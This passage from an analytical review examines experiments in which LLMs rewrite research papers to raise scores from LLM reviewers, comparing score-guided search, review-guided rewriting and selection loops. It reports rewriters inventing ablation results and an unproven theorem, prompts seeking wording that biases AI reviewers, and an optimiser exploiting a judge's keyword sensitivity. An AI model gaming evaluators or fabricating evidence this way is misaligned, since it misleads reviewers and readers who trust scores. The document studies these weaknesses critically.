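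The gains also carried over to other models and review prompts, but for fewer papers. This drop in the success rate is the better measure of how much the gains were specific to one reviewer. The researchers point out that the successful rewrites gained about as much as before, but a rewrite that gained much less would not have been significant, so it would not have counted as a success.

### What the search picks up

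The successful abstracts raised the grades for soundness and contribution more than the grade for presentation, as the assertive framing in the previous section did. This is strange because the methods and evidence in the rest of the paper hadn't changed. The reviewer's assessment of the science may depend partly on how the abstract introduces it.

Greater familiarity may not be the reason. The researchers report that abstracts from the rewriting strategy were slightly less predictable to GPT-2 XL, an old language model, than the originals. But the formula they print for this measure gives predictable text a low fluency score instead of a high one, so it is unclear which abstracts were more predictable.

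A search can exploit a weakness in a judge without prior information about it. In a case outside peer review, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that raised a score from an LLM judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The judge was sensitive to particular keywords, and the optimiser copied them, which was easier than making the output more precise. Nothing in the record of earlier changes had indicated that the judge was sensitive to them.

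More computation should make such searches more effective, but there is little evidence of this for AI reviewers. The Oxford and MBZUAI researchers ran a longer search on one paper for which the normal search had found no significant gain, using 50 rounds instead of five and eight reviews of each abstract. The rating rose by about 1 point on top of an earlier gain of 0.5. If the search used that same rating to choose the abstract, luck could again explain much of the rise. The best of 200 equally good abstracts would appear 0.97 points better than the original if the scores of individual reviews had a standard deviation of 1 point, and about half a point better if the standard deviation were 0.5.

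## Revision guided by a reviewer's written comments

An author who sees only a rating of 5 knows that the AI reviewer found the paper just short of acceptable, but not why. In Kaneko's search, the rewriter had to infer the reviewer's preferences from scores alone. A written review shows the author which weaknesses the reviewer saw and which strengths a revision should keep. If the reviewer of the caching paper objects to the small number of datasets and praises the method's simplicity, a rewriter can revise the passage about datasets and leave the description of the method unchanged.

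Comments are also useful because an AI reviewer writes its criticisms before its rating, and they can influence that rating. If a revision keeps a criticism out of the next review, that criticism can't affect the next rating. The criticisms in the first review may not have caused its rating, however, since both could follow from a general impression of the paper.

Many of the comments are generic. Baumann and colleagues counted repeated phrases in AI reviews of 60 papers and found "how does the method handle" in Claude Sonnet 4.5's reviews of 13 of the papers. In a sample of 2,000 ICLR reviews with human involvement, no phrase of that length appeared in more than 0.5% of the reviews. A rewriter that answers such questions will add similar material to many papers.

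### One review and one rewrite

The simplest form of review-guided revision uses one review and one rewrite. Baumann and colleagues call their version "paper laundering" and define it as cosmetic rewriting, but their prompts call for much more. All four prompts include the AI review, with its rating, summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions. They tell the rewriter to aim for a rating of 10 by keeping the strengths, addressing every weakness, answering the questions and adding missing content. One also asks for wording that will bias an AI reviewer towards the paper. The rewriter has to keep all figures and tables, leave the appendix unchanged and stay within 5% of the original length.

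The experiment used 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers. It combined two rewriters (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4), three AI reviewers (the same two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and the four prompts, for a total of 24 conditions. Ratings rose by an average of 0.45 points across all conditions, on a scale from 1 to 10, at a cost of about $0.25 per paper. With every reviewer, ratings rose for more papers than they fell. The reviewers could give ratings to one decimal place, so the average can include many gains too small to appear on ICLR's own scale.

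Chance is unlikely to explain this gain. The papers were not selected for low scores, and the experiment did not keep the best of several rewrites. If single reviews had a standard deviation of 1 point, noise would move the average over all conditions by only about 0.08 points.

GPT-5.4 was the better rewriter with every reviewer and prompt. An earlier version of the experiment, with GPT-5.1 as the only rewriter, found a gain of just 0.28 points. The two GPT reviewers tended to raise their ratings more than Claude did, which Baumann and colleagues attribute to self-preference. But both rewriters were GPT models, so the GPT reviewers may instead be easier to influence, whichever model does the rewriting.

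The experiment also can't show how much the comments contributed, because every rewriter received them. Li and colleagues included a control without comments and found that guidance from a review did not consistently beat an unguided second pass.

### Additions without evidence

An AI review often calls for something that a rewriter cannot supply. One example is an ablation, an experiment that removes or varies one part of a method to see how much that part matters. If the paper already reports the results, the rewriter can make them more prominent. If not, the rewriter can only explain why they are missing or invent them.

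Baumann and colleagues compared the original and rewritten text of five papers that had gained at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, such as more confident abstracts and longer accounts of the contributions. But one rewrite contained a new ablation section with invented accuracy figures, and another stated a new theorem without a proof. A third had a section answering the reviewer's questions with generic explanations. Rewriters also added interpretations that the experiments did not support.

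Because all five papers had large gains, they don't show how common such inventions are among all the rewrites. They also don't show that the inventions raised the scores, since the same papers had new abstracts and introductions. The prompts probably encouraged the inventions, because they required the rewriter to add missing comparisons when it couldn't run experiments, which left it few honest ways to comply.

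The rewrites also contained more hedges, although AI reviewers tend to penalise hedging. On average, the rewriter added 52 hedging words per paper and removed 29. It also added 34 words of emphasis, such as "robust", and removed 23. The rewriter may have added hedges because it was told to make sure all claims were well supported and appropriately scoped. A net increase of 23 hedging words in a whole paper is small compared with the heavily hedged versions in *Style over Substance?*, and the other changes evidently outweighed any penalty.

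### Papers that become more alike

The papers resembled each other more after rewriting. Baumann and colleagues embedded each paper's abstract and introduction and compared the papers in pairs. The average similarity rose from 0.497 to 0.529, where 1 would mean identical embeddings. Given how much the change varied across pairs, a rise of this size implies that roughly five out of six pairs became more alike.

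The reported significance is overstated because the test treats the pairs as independent, although each paper appears in many of them. The number of pairs is also puzzling. Sixty papers form 1,770 pairs, but the analysis reports 6,903, the number 118 texts would form. Neither problem makes the rise itself implausible.

Generic comments could contribute to this convergence, since they lead to similar additions. But an LLM that rewrites 60 introductions will probably make them more alike even without comments, and the experiment has no control condition that would separate the two causes. Baumann and colleagues worry that authors everywhere would drift towards the style AI reviewers reward. Their data cover only one round of rewriting by two models from one company, so they are better evidence for the direction of this drift than for how far it would spread.

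### A loop that keeps the better-reviewed version

Yang and colleagues alternated between reviewing and rewriting for up to eight rounds and set stricter limits on what could change. The rewriter could rework the framing sections and rephrase the technical ones, but it could not change the evidence or add claims that the original paper didn't support. It could add other material, such as a summary table or a formal proposition that restated a known relationship.

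The system starts with three AI reviews of the original paper. In each round, one part of the system reads the latest reviews and identifies recurring perceptions of the paper, noting how frequent and severe each one is. Another part chooses responses from a list of more than 20 kinds of edit. It has to respond to every severe criticism, avoid approaches that made earlier reviews worse, and protect strengths that reviewers praised. The system then edits the paper and obtains three new reviews.

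A separate step decides whether to keep the new version. An LLM judge compares each new review with a review of the original and estimates two changes on scales from −10 to +10: Δ_strength, the change in perceived strengths, and Δ_severity, the change in the severity of the weaknesses. A version can pass only if

Δ_strength > 1

Δ_severity < 1

Δ_strength − Δ_severity > 0.8

If it passes, the system calculates

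selection score = 0.8 × average rating + 0.2 × (Δ_strength − Δ_severity)

and keeps the version if this score is higher than that of the best version so far. Otherwise the next round starts again from the earlier version.

A four-point improvement in the comments therefore counts as much as one rating point. Suppose two versions pass. The first has an average rating of 5.33 and an improvement of 3 in its comments, and the second has a rating of 5 and an improvement of 6. Their selection scores are 4.86 and 5.20, so the system selects the second version despite its lower rating. The procedure is thus less purely a search for high ratings than Kaneko's.

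### The size of the gain

Yang and colleagues tested the system on more than 500 unpublished preprints that LLM reviewers had rated in a moderate range. The same model served as rewriter and reviewer:

| AI reviewer | Original | Revised | Score gain | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | +1.47 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | +1.24 | 79.8% |
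| GPT-5 mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | +0.91 | 58.4% |
| Average | | | +1.21 | 75.1% |

On a subset of papers scored by the two Claude reviewers, a single rewrite like that of Baumann and colleagues raised scores by 0.25 to 0.33 points, while the full system raised them by 1.02 to 1.53.

Keeping the best of eight versions creates a selection effect, but it should be small here. The average standard deviation of repeat ratings was 0.28 points for Sonnet 4, 0.10 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.19 for GPT-5 mini. With three reviews per version, the best of eight equally good versions would appear, on average, 0.23, 0.08 and 0.16 points better than the original, respectively, which is a small part of each gain. Chance could matter more for papers whose repeat ratings from the same reviewer vary between 3 and 5. But given the average of 0.28, such papers can make up at most about 30% of the sample even for Sonnet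 4.

Ratings from other models support this, since those models played no part in choosing the versions. On a subset of papers, ratings rose by an average of 1.42 points with the model used in the loop and 0.88 with the other two. The gains with the other models varied widely. Papers revised for Sonnet 4.5 gained 1.93 points with Sonnet 4, more than with Sonnet 4.5 itself, while papers revised for GPT-5 mini gained only 0.13 with Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4's ratings seem easy to raise whichever model the revision targeted.

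It is less clear whether the revised papers still made the same claims. Three people compared 30 originals with their revisions without knowing which was which, and rated five aspects from 0 (materially different) to 2 (preserved). The experimental setup averaged 1.93 and the method 1.87, but reported results averaged 1.60 and the main claims only 0.97. By Yang and colleagues' threshold, 20 of the 30 pairs had the same scientific content. They interpret the low score for claims as a change in narrative framing. But if a revision makes a conclusion stronger while the evidence stays the same, it changes what the paper asserts as well as how the paper is framed.

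### Ten rounds without keeping the best

Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) found much smaller effects in an independent test, *Review Arcade*. They ran ten rounds of review and editing on 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the main computational-linguistics conferences. The same open model, Qwen3.6-35B, reviewed and edited the papers. In each round it made a limited edit of a permitted type, and the edit stayed in the paper even if the next score was lower.

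They tried three sets of instructions and also had the model review the unedited papers ten times. The table compares the first score with the last:

| Instructions to the editor | Score rose | Unchanged | Score fell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No editing | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Based on Baumann and colleagues' prompt | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Superficial edits only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Anything that helps, including fabrication | 36% | 36% | 28% |

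In the control row, where papers were not edited, more than a quarter still scored higher, so superficial edits raised that share by only 9 percentage points. Superficial edits were the only kind with a statistically significant effect over the whole sample at the strict threshold that Hatzel and colleagues used. The effect was larger for rejected papers, where scores rose for 42% and fell for 19%.

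Allowing the editor to fabricate content did not raise scores further. It rarely invented results and nearly always added methodological detail instead. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that these additions may have introduced inconsistencies that lowered the next review's scores, or that safety training may have restrained the model. Either way, the invented material in Baumann and colleagues' rewrites may not be what raised the scores.

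Several differences could explain why Yang and colleagues' gains were so much larger. Their models were stronger, their edits covered the whole paper, and their system discarded versions that got worse reviews. Without that last step, a bad edit stays in the paper and later rounds build on it.

### More praise, but not always less criticism

Yang and colleagues' judge assessed strengths and weaknesses separately, which makes it possible to see which part of a review changed. Perceived strengths rose in 86.1% of all rounds, including those whose version the system later discarded. Weaknesses became milder in 68.4% of rounds and were judged worse in 31.6%. The combinations were:

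| | Weaknesses milder | Weaknesses worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strengths rose | 67.7% | 18.4% |
| Strengths did not rise | 0.7% | 13.2% |

(The bottom row follows from the totals.)

In nearly a fifth of rounds, the AI reviewer both praised the paper more and criticised it more severely. Even among the rounds in which the overall score rose, its criticism became more severe in 15.8%.

The most likely reason is that rewriting a paper can give the reviewer something to praise more easily than it can resolve a criticism. If a revised introduction claims that a method is the first of its kind, the reviewer can repeat that claim as a strength. But if the criticism is that the experiments cover too few datasets, rewriting can't add more, and a paragraph defending the choice may draw attention to the gap. The system's design may also have contributed, because it protected praised passages from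 later edits.

However, some of the 31.6% of rounds in which criticism got worse must be due to chance rather than to revisions that backfired, and so must some of the 12.4% in which strengths declined. If a judge compared two reviews of an unchanged paper, the second would be harsher about half the time. Yang and colleagues don't report this comparison.

The bottom row of the table also suggests that praise and criticism don't respond entirely separately, since criticism almost never became milder unless praise increased as well. Both may partly reflect one general impression of the paper, either the reviewer's or the judge's, with specific criticisms added that are harder to change.

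### Repositioning and polishing

Some kinds of edit appeared in successful rounds more often than others. Yang and colleagues calculated how often the system accepted a version when the round included a given kind of edit:

| Kind of edit | Versions accepted |
| --- | --- |
| Repositioning the paper against related work | 49.3% |
| Expanding the discussion of existing results | 44.9% |
| Removing self-deprecating wording | 40.0% |
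| Reframing the abstract | 37.4% |
| Strengthening the list of contributions | 36.8% |
| *All rounds* | *30.8%* |
| Reformatting tables | 29.8% |
| Polishing local wording | 27.8% |
| Adding algorithm boxes | 26.5% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers respond more to how a paper presents its place in the field than to better prose. This agrees with Li and colleagues' experiment, in which changing the framing of novelty affected ratings, but changing vocabulary and syntax did not. Yang and colleagues' conclusion also makes clarity a less likely explanation for the gains, since polishing the prose should improve clarity most directly.

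But the figures are correlations. A round usually combined several kinds of edit, and the system chose them in response to the reviews, so papers with different problems received different edits. Timing also matters, because a stronger contribution list appeared in 87.2% of the first successful rounds but was less effective later, when the easy improvements had already been made. The division between reframing and surface editing isn't always clear either. Yang and colleagues classify removing self-deprecating words such as "preliminary" as a surface edit, yet it was among the more successful edits, which fits the earlier evidence that AI reviewers penalise expressions of doubt.

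Repositioning probably worked in part because these reviewers received a PDF and had no way to search the literature. Such a reviewer depends on its training and on the paper's own account of earlier work, and has trouble detecting when that account is too favourable.

### From 3 to 6 on the same evidence

One of Yang and colleagues' papers shows how the individual criticisms changed. It proposes a new measure of how well a simplified representation of a dataset preserves the structure of the original, and tests it on two datasets with five methods. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the paper a 3, listing five strengths and six weaknesses. After a revision that left the datasets, the methods and every number unchanged, it gave the paper a 6, and the grades for soundness, presentation and contribution each rose from 2 to 3.

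| Original criticism | Change in the paper | Next review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No comparison with similar measures | An explanation of why one comparison is impractical | Milder criticism |
| Only two datasets | A description of the two as "complementary data regimes" | Milder criticism, and the phrase reappears as praise |
| No analysis of computing cost | An analysis added to the discussion | Criticism gone |
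| Results close to those of an existing measure | A passage presenting the new measure as complementary | Criticism gone |
| No clear guidance for users | A longer discussion with acknowledged limitations | Praise for practical usefulness |
| Theory not rigorously established | A known relationship restated as a formal proposition | Milder criticism |

The second row shows the clearest failure of judgement. Calling two datasets complementary doesn't make them stronger evidence unless the authors explain what each contributes. The reviewer listed this description as a strength, but also kept a weaker form of the objection. The reviewer also credited the paper with theoretical support, although the proposition contained no new mathematics.

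Other changes are easier to defend. If the added analysis of how much computing the method needs is correct, it answers the criticism, and a human reviewer would drop the objection too. Explaining why a comparison is impractical can also be useful, even though it doesn't replace the comparison. Yang and colleagues say that the revision resolved none of the six weaknesses at the level of scientific content. That claim seems too strong for the criticism about computing needs, and possibly for the one about guidance to users. Human experts also preferred revised papers in *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), choosing the version from a similar loop over the original 79% of the time.

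The next review also contained two new weaknesses: the lack of a test on practical tasks and an incomplete analysis of one parameter. Both matched limitations acknowledged in the revised paper. Yang and colleagues think these admissions steered the reviewer away from more serious problems. The reviewer may instead simply repeat a paper's claims about itself, flattering or not. Either explanation would mean that the reviewer relies heavily on the paper's own assessment. But this is a single paper, chosen because its review changed so much, so it can't show how often each kind of change occurs.

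### Where the gains stop

When a paper's weaknesses came from concrete gaps in its experiments, such as a test on a single dataset, rewording raised its ratings only to around 5.0 to 5.5, short of the weak-accept threshold of 6. Most of the improvement came in the first few rounds, and more rounds helped these papers little. The average revised paper also stayed below 6 with both Claude reviewers, although some papers crossed the threshold.

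A system that can run new experiments can address such gaps directly. Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, gave an AI system the text and code of 30 ICLR papers, 25 of them rejected and five borderline acceptances. Over five rounds, the system could add baselines, run ablations and report the results, but it could not replace a paper's central idea. The reviewer that guided most of the revisions scored the best version of each paper 1.16 points above the original. An outside AI reviewer scored the version it rated highest 0.65 points above the original. Both figures include a selection effect. If repeat scores had a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest-scoring of five versions exactly as good as the original would appear 0.58 points better on average.

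By Vats and colleagues' count, the system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing baselines, weak evidence or unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea itself, such as a lack of novelty.

The surviving objections to novelty were mostly well founded. Vats and colleagues checked 14 that cited specific earlier work and found that all 23 cited papers existed and supported the objection. Their AI reviewer searched an index of about a million papers before judging novelty, so it had evidence that the manuscript's authors did not control. This may be why it still raised these objections in the last round, while a better account of related work often helped with Yang and colleagues' reviewers. The two systems also differ in other ways. For example, Vats and colleagues' system was told to record an objection as unresolved rather than recast the paper as a different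 project.

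## Whether the feedback itself raises the score

A review gives a rewriter information, but it usually comes with extra passes, more freedom to edit and selection of the best of several versions. The rewriter's instructions may also name a higher rating as the goal.

Even without comments, a second pass can fix what the first one missed, and keeping the best version helps whenever versions differ or seem to differ. A rewriter with access to the introduction can restate the paper's novelty, which AI reviewers respond to. A rewriter that aims for a score of 10 may choose bolder wording than one that aims for clarity.

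The rewriter can use comments as advice, and a program can use the next set of comments to decide whether to keep the revision. Yang and colleagues' system does both. Selecting revisions this way could raise scores even if the advice were worthless, as long as some revisions happened to be better than others.

### A second pass with and without a review

Li and colleagues tested the feedback most directly. Their rewriter models first produced a joint rewrite, using one prompt that asked for the favourable version of all six kinds of framing. In the unguided condition, the same model then rewrote this draft with the same prompt. In the guided condition, it reviewed its own draft as an AI reviewer would, then used the review to rewrite the draft, with instructions to preserve the strengths and address the weaknesses and questions. The study kept every rewrite regardless of its score, so selection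 could not have raised the scores.

These are the average gains over the original papers, across all five AI reviewers:

| Rewriter and review prompt | One pass | Guided second pass | Unguided second pass | Guided minus unguided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8, standard | +0.289 | +0.396 | +0.410 | −0.008 |
| Opus 4.8, strict | +0.463 | +0.557 | +0.624 | −0.067 |
| GPT-5.5, standard | +0.021 | +0.015 | about +0.05 | −0.035 |
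| GPT-5.5, strict | +0.045 | +0.032 | about +0.07 | −0.042 |

(The approximate figures follow from the other columns. The first row doesn't quite add up, probably because a few reviews are missing.)

With Opus 4.8, a second pass guided by a review added about 0.1 points to the gain from one pass. The control, an unguided second pass, added slightly more (0.12 points under the standard prompt and 0.16 under the strict one), so the extra gain does not appear to come from the review. A third unguided pass added little. GPT-5.5 gained little in any condition, reaching only +0.08 and +0.15 after three unguided passes.

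The difference between the guided and unguided versions is fairly precise because the original's rating cancels out and each figure in the last column covers 120 papers and five reviewers. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, noise would move each of these figures by about 0.06 points and their average of −0.04 by about 0.03. Chance differences between rewrites add some uncertainty, but the results are hard to reconcile with an average benefit of 0.1 points from the review.

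Li and colleagues call the comparison descriptive rather than causal because the two conditions started from separately generated first drafts. But the same model wrote both drafts from the same original with the same prompt, so neither condition should have had better drafts on average. Separate drafts mainly add noise, unless the model or its software changed between the two batches.

A more serious problem is that the guided pass also told the rewriter to tone down anything the review called overstated, too broad or needlessly complex. In the same study, cautious claims of novelty lowered papers' scores by a third of a point. A rewriter that followed a complaint about overclaiming could therefore have lost the points it gained by answering the other criticisms. The result applies more to authors who take a review's objections to their claims seriously than to those who use the helpful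 comments and ignore the rest.

The comments also came from the rewriting model, while most of the final ratings came from other models. An author trying to satisfy a particular reviewer would rather have that reviewer's comments. The study comes close to this with GPT-5.5, which rewrote the papers, reviewed its own drafts and was one of the five final reviewers. Even then, GPT-5.5 rated the guided versions lower than the unguided ones, by 0.025 points under the standard prompt and 0.134 under the strict one. But with only one reviewer, noise alone could move these figures by about 0.065 points, even though GPT-5.5's ratings vary little between repeats, so a benefit of 0.1 points under the standard prompt is still possible. GPT-5.5 also gained little from any kind of rewriting, which makes it a poor test of what guidance can do.

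GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 rated Opus 4.8's guided revisions 0.06 to 0.10 points higher than its unguided ones under both prompts, while the other three reviewers rated them 0.05 to 0.28 points lower. GPT-5.5's and Sonnet 5's ratings of the original papers also agreed best with human ratings. Perhaps guided revision makes improvements that only the better reviewers detect. The differences are small, though, and the pattern was not predicted in advance, so it needs a test on new papers.

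Feedback-guided revision also allows more kinds of changes, but the joint rewrites suggest that a longer list of things to improve doesn't guarantee a higher score. The gains from Opus 4.8's six separate favourable rewrites add up to 1.1 points under the standard prompt and 1.4 under the strict one. Its joint rewrite gained only 0.29 and 0.46, less than the 0.32 and 0.56 it gained by changing only the framing of the evidence. GPT-5.5's joint rewrites scored slightly below the average of its single ones.

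### Four methods on the same papers

Yang and colleagues reported much larger gains from feedback, so it matters what their rewriters received. They compared four methods on a subset of their papers, probably 60, since all the success rates are whole sixtieths. The last two columns give the average gains with Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 as the reviewer:

| Method | Comments | Rounds | Selection | What it edits | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 |
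| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single guided rewrite | One set | 1 | None | Whole paper | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| Abstract search | Every round, with scores | 8, with 3 abstracts each | Presumably keeps the best | Abstract | +0.46 | +0.27 |
| Research agent | Unclear | 8 | No acceptance test | Whole paper | +0.90 | +0.55 |
| Full system | Every round | Up to 8 | Acceptance test, keeps the best | Framing and other prose | +1.53 | +1.02 |

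Yang and colleagues conclude that their system needs all three of its main components: repeated rounds, freedom to edit beyond the abstract, and edits chosen in response to the reviews. But the methods they compare differ in several ways at once. Compared with the single rewrite, for example, the full system has up to seven more rounds, an acceptance test, and a list of more than 20 kinds of edit.

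The abstract search also differs from Kaneko's in that it produced 24 abstracts instead of 256 and gave the rewriter full reviews as well as scores. Because the rewriter had both, we can't conclude from the search's modest gain that scores are less useful than comments. Luck may also have contributed to the gain. If each abstract received three reviews and the reported score is the one that decided the winner, the best of 24 equally good abstracts would appear 0.32 points better with Sonnet 4 and 0.11 points better with Sonnet 4.5.

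The research agent is the most informative of the four. It used the same number of rounds and reviews as the full system, but it worked from a fixed list of common edits, such as strengthening the list of contributions and rewriting the abstract, instead of choosing edits to suit the criticisms. Yang and colleagues also did not give it the aim of gaming the review. It still achieved 59% of the full system's gain with Sonnet 4 and 54% with Sonnet 4.5, so more than half of the gain doesn't depend on tailoring the edits to the comments or on trying to game the review.

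It is unclear whether the research agent read the reviews. If it didn't, then eight rounds without comments raised scores more than twice as much as one round with them. If it did, all four methods used feedback, so comparing them can't show what feedback adds.

The full system scored another 0.63 points higher than the research agent with Sonnet 4 and 0.47 points higher with Sonnet 4.5. These gains reflect the combined effect of aiming to game the review, tailoring the edits and applying the acceptance test.

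### How much selection could explain

Selection alone might account for this last step. Luck would contribute only about 0.2 points with Sonnet 4 and 0.1 with Sonnet 4.5, as calculated earlier. The rest would have to come from real differences between the versions.

If the true scores of the eight versions have a standard deviation of s, and σ is the noise in an average of three reviews, then the best-scoring version should appear better than the average one by

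1.42 × √(s² + σ²)

Setting this equal to the observed steps of 0.63 and 0.47 points gives an s of about 0.41 for Sonnet 4 and 0.33 for Sonnet 4.5. Scores for different revisions of a whole paper could plausibly vary that much. The system also builds each new revision on the best one so far, so smaller differences could add up to the same gain. This calculation assumes that the research agent didn't keep its best version either, and it shows only that selection would be enough to produce the gain.

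The system's own record suggests that much of the improvement came from selecting among revisions. The rewriter had comments to work from in every round, but the system accepted only 30.8% of its revisions. In the rejected rounds, praise still increased 79.9% of the time, but criticism became harsher 45.3% of the time. Criticism became harsher in 31.6% of all rounds, so the system must have rejected nearly every revision with this effect. Revising in response to a review therefore often led to harsher criticism. The acceptance test was designed to discard such revisions, and a loop without it would have kept them. Hatzel and colleagues ran a loop without such a test and found much smaller effects.

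A wider comparison points the same way. In the table, two figures in a row refer to different prompts or reviewers:

| Experiment | Comments as advice | Best version kept | What it edits | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues, unguided second pass (Opus 4.8) | No | No | Whole paper | +0.41, +0.62 |
| Li and colleagues, guided second pass (Opus 4.8) | Yes | No | Whole paper | +0.40, +0.56 |
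| Baumann and colleagues, one rewrite | Yes | No | Whole paper | +0.45 |
| Oxford and MBZUAI search | No | Yes | Abstract | about +0.3, +0.5 |
| Yang and colleagues, abstract search | Yes | Yes | Abstract | +0.27, +0.46 |
| Yang and colleagues, full system | Yes | Yes | Framing and other prose | +1.02, +1.53 |

Comments made no visible difference in the two second passes or the two abstract searches. Average scores rose by more than a point only where a system both revised most of the paper and kept the best version.

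These experiments used different papers and reviewers, however, and Yang and colleagues' papers had more room to rise. Their subset started at an average of 3.88 with Sonnet 4, while Li and colleagues' originals averaged 5.4 with GPT-5.5 and 5.2 with Sonnet 5 under the standard prompt. After Opus 4.8's joint rewrite, papers that GPT-5.5 had first rated 3 gained 0.83 points and those it had rated 5 gained 0.25. With Sonnet 5, the gains were 0.62 and 0.22. At these rates, a mixture of 3s and 5s averaging 3.88 would have gained about 0.57 points with GPT-5.5 and 0.44 with Sonnet 5, compared with 0.09 and 0.19 for all the papers. Some of this larger gain is regression to the mean, but lower starting scores could explain a few tenths of a point of the disagreement between the two studies.

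Selection for one reviewer's quirks cannot explain the whole gain either. The full system's revisions also gained an average of 0.88 points when scored by models that had not guided them. Gains were similar across review forms, relative to each form's scale. With Sonnet 4.5 as the reviewer, revisions made for the ICLR form gained 1.20 points on that form, 0.60 on the NeurIPS form and 0.53 on the ICML form. The last two had six-point scales in this study, so the three gains are 13%, 12% and 11% of each form's range. The system had found versions that AI reviewers prefer more generally, and it could have found them by following good advice or by discarding bad revisions.

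Selection therefore probably explains a large part of the disagreement, and different starting scores explain another part. The table has no row for whole-paper revision with selection but without comments, the combination that would show whether Yang and colleagues' system needs the comments.

### The quality of the comments

Feedback may also fail because the comments are poor. *FeedEval* (Chu, Kim and Yi, 2026) tested how much the quality of feedback matters for school essays. GPT-5.1 wrote eight pieces of feedback on each essay for each trait in the marking rubric, such as word choice or organisation. Three small models trained for the purpose then graded the feedback on specificity, helpfulness and validity. Specific feedback refers to particular passages and covers much of the essay, helpful feedback proposes concrete changes, and valid feedback matches the rubric's description of the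 essay's level.

Two small LLMs, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, acted as students and revised the essays using either the best or the worst of the eight pieces of feedback. Scores from an essay-scoring model rose more when the revisions used the best feedback. Three education experts compared 300 pairs of revisions by the larger LLM and preferred the one based on better feedback 70.3% of the time.

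The experts rated the best feedback 4.67 out of 5 for usefulness and the worst 1.30. Yet the worse feedback led to the better essay in nearly 30% of pairs. Since the experiment compares good feedback with bad, it can't show that good feedback is better than none.

LLMs are not very reliable at recognising good feedback unless trained to. When GPT-5.1 picked the best and worst of the eight pieces of feedback, its "best" did not consistently produce larger gains than its "worst". In a separate test, GPT-5.1 agreed with the experts on which of two pieces of feedback was more helpful 62% of the time, compared with 86% for the trained model.

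This could help explain why guidance added so little in peer review. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviews often contain stock questions that would fit many papers, and such questions would do badly on specificity. The rewriter's ability matters too. A model with a billion parameters may need to be told that an essay lacks examples, but Opus 4.8 can probably find most of a paper's weaknesses without help, so a review by the same model may contain little that it would have missed on a second pass.

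### The length of the comments

Feedback can even make a text worse. In *Feedback as an Interface*, Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026) had seven open models translate sentences from the British and German parliaments. Another model, or the translator itself, gave each translation a score out of 100 with comments, and the translator revised its work once. To test the effect of the comments' form, the researchers had an LLM rewrite them in a short and a detailed version that kept the same score, main issue and recommendation. The short version averaged less than half the length of the original comments. The researchers scored the results with xCOMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, so the model that wrote the comments did not also judge the outcome.

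| Translation | Average xCOMET score |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 83.46 |
| Revised with short comments | 83.30 |
| Revised with the evaluator's own comments | 82.13 |
| Revised with detailed comments | 80.67 |

Short comments did better than detailed ones for all 42 combinations of translator and language pair, but did not improve on the originals. The two averages differ by 0.16, which means little because the average for the originals covers a larger set of translations. A second pass without feedback did slightly improve on the originals. Li and colleagues' experiment also found that going over the text again helped a little and that adding an evaluator's comments did not.

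Liu and colleagues suggest that models can over-edit translations that are already strong. Even a minor or mistaken criticism can prompt a translator to change something, and a long comment can prompt more changes. Translators did worst with their own comments, scoring 81.40. Li and colleagues' guided rewriters also worked from their own comments, so their experiment may have tested one of the less useful forms of feedback.

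Part of the harm from the detailed comments may come from the LLM that reworded them, since they were about as long as the evaluator's own comments but led to worse translations. Short comments still had an advantage when the evaluators wrote both the short and the detailed feedback themselves.

It is unclear how far this applies to research papers. The translators had 7 to 27 billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading models have, and a single sentence offers much less to improve than a paper. But an AI review with a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions resembles the detailed comments more than the short ones. A rewriter might do better if given only the two or three most important criticisms, which would be easy to test.

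### A deciding experiment

A better experiment would vary the comments and the selection separately. Every paper would first get one rewrite, and all conditions would start from that same draft. The target reviewer would review the draft, and the rewriter would then produce four new versions in each of three conditions:

- With real comments, it receives the target reviewer's review of this draft.
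- With mismatched comments, it receives the same reviewer's review of another paper from the same field, with a similar rating and length.
- With no comments, it receives only the request to revise the draft again.

Every condition would have the same editing limits and stated goal, and no single condition would get an extra instruction to tone down claims. The rewriter would have to ignore any comment that didn't apply, since it could otherwise fill papers with irrelevant additions in response to the mismatched reviews.

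Mismatched comments are needed because a review affects a rewriter in ways unrelated to the particular paper. It contains advice that suits almost any paper, such as stating the limitations, and it may simply prompt the model to edit more. Chan and Mora Jimenez used a similar control, shuffling the scores among an LLM's earlier attempts. The difference between real and mismatched comments would measure the value of information about this paper, while the difference between mismatched and no comments would measure the effect of having any review.

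The same rewrites can be used to measure the effect of selection. The target reviewer would rate all twelve versions three times, and these ratings would determine the best version in each condition. It would then rate all twelve again. In each condition, the average of the new ratings across all four versions gives the result without selection, and the new ratings of the chosen version give the result with selection. Two outside reviewers would also rate the versions to show how much of each effect is specific to the target.

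This design could also detect one way both studies might be right. Comments may make revisions vary more in quality without improving the average, because some criticisms lead to a good solution and others to a clumsy defence. Suppose the true scores of eight versions have a standard deviation of 0.2 points without comments and 0.4 with them. If the reviewer could identify the best version perfectly, selecting it would add 0.28 points without comments and 0.57 with them. Comments would then add nothing in an experiment like Li and colleagues', which kept every rewrite, but nearly 0.3 points in a system like Yang and colleagues'.

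About 160 papers would be enough to detect an average difference of 0.1 points between real and mismatched comments before selection. This assumes that the target reviewer gives each version two fresh ratings, that repeat ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and that the true scores of different versions and the true benefit of comments across papers each have a standard deviation of 0.3. The estimate of the effect of selection would be less precise because it depends on one version per condition. At the average prices Li and colleagues paid, about $5 per rewrite and 20 cents per review, the experiment would cost roughly $14,000, a little under half what they spent on theirs.

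## Whether a higher score means a better text

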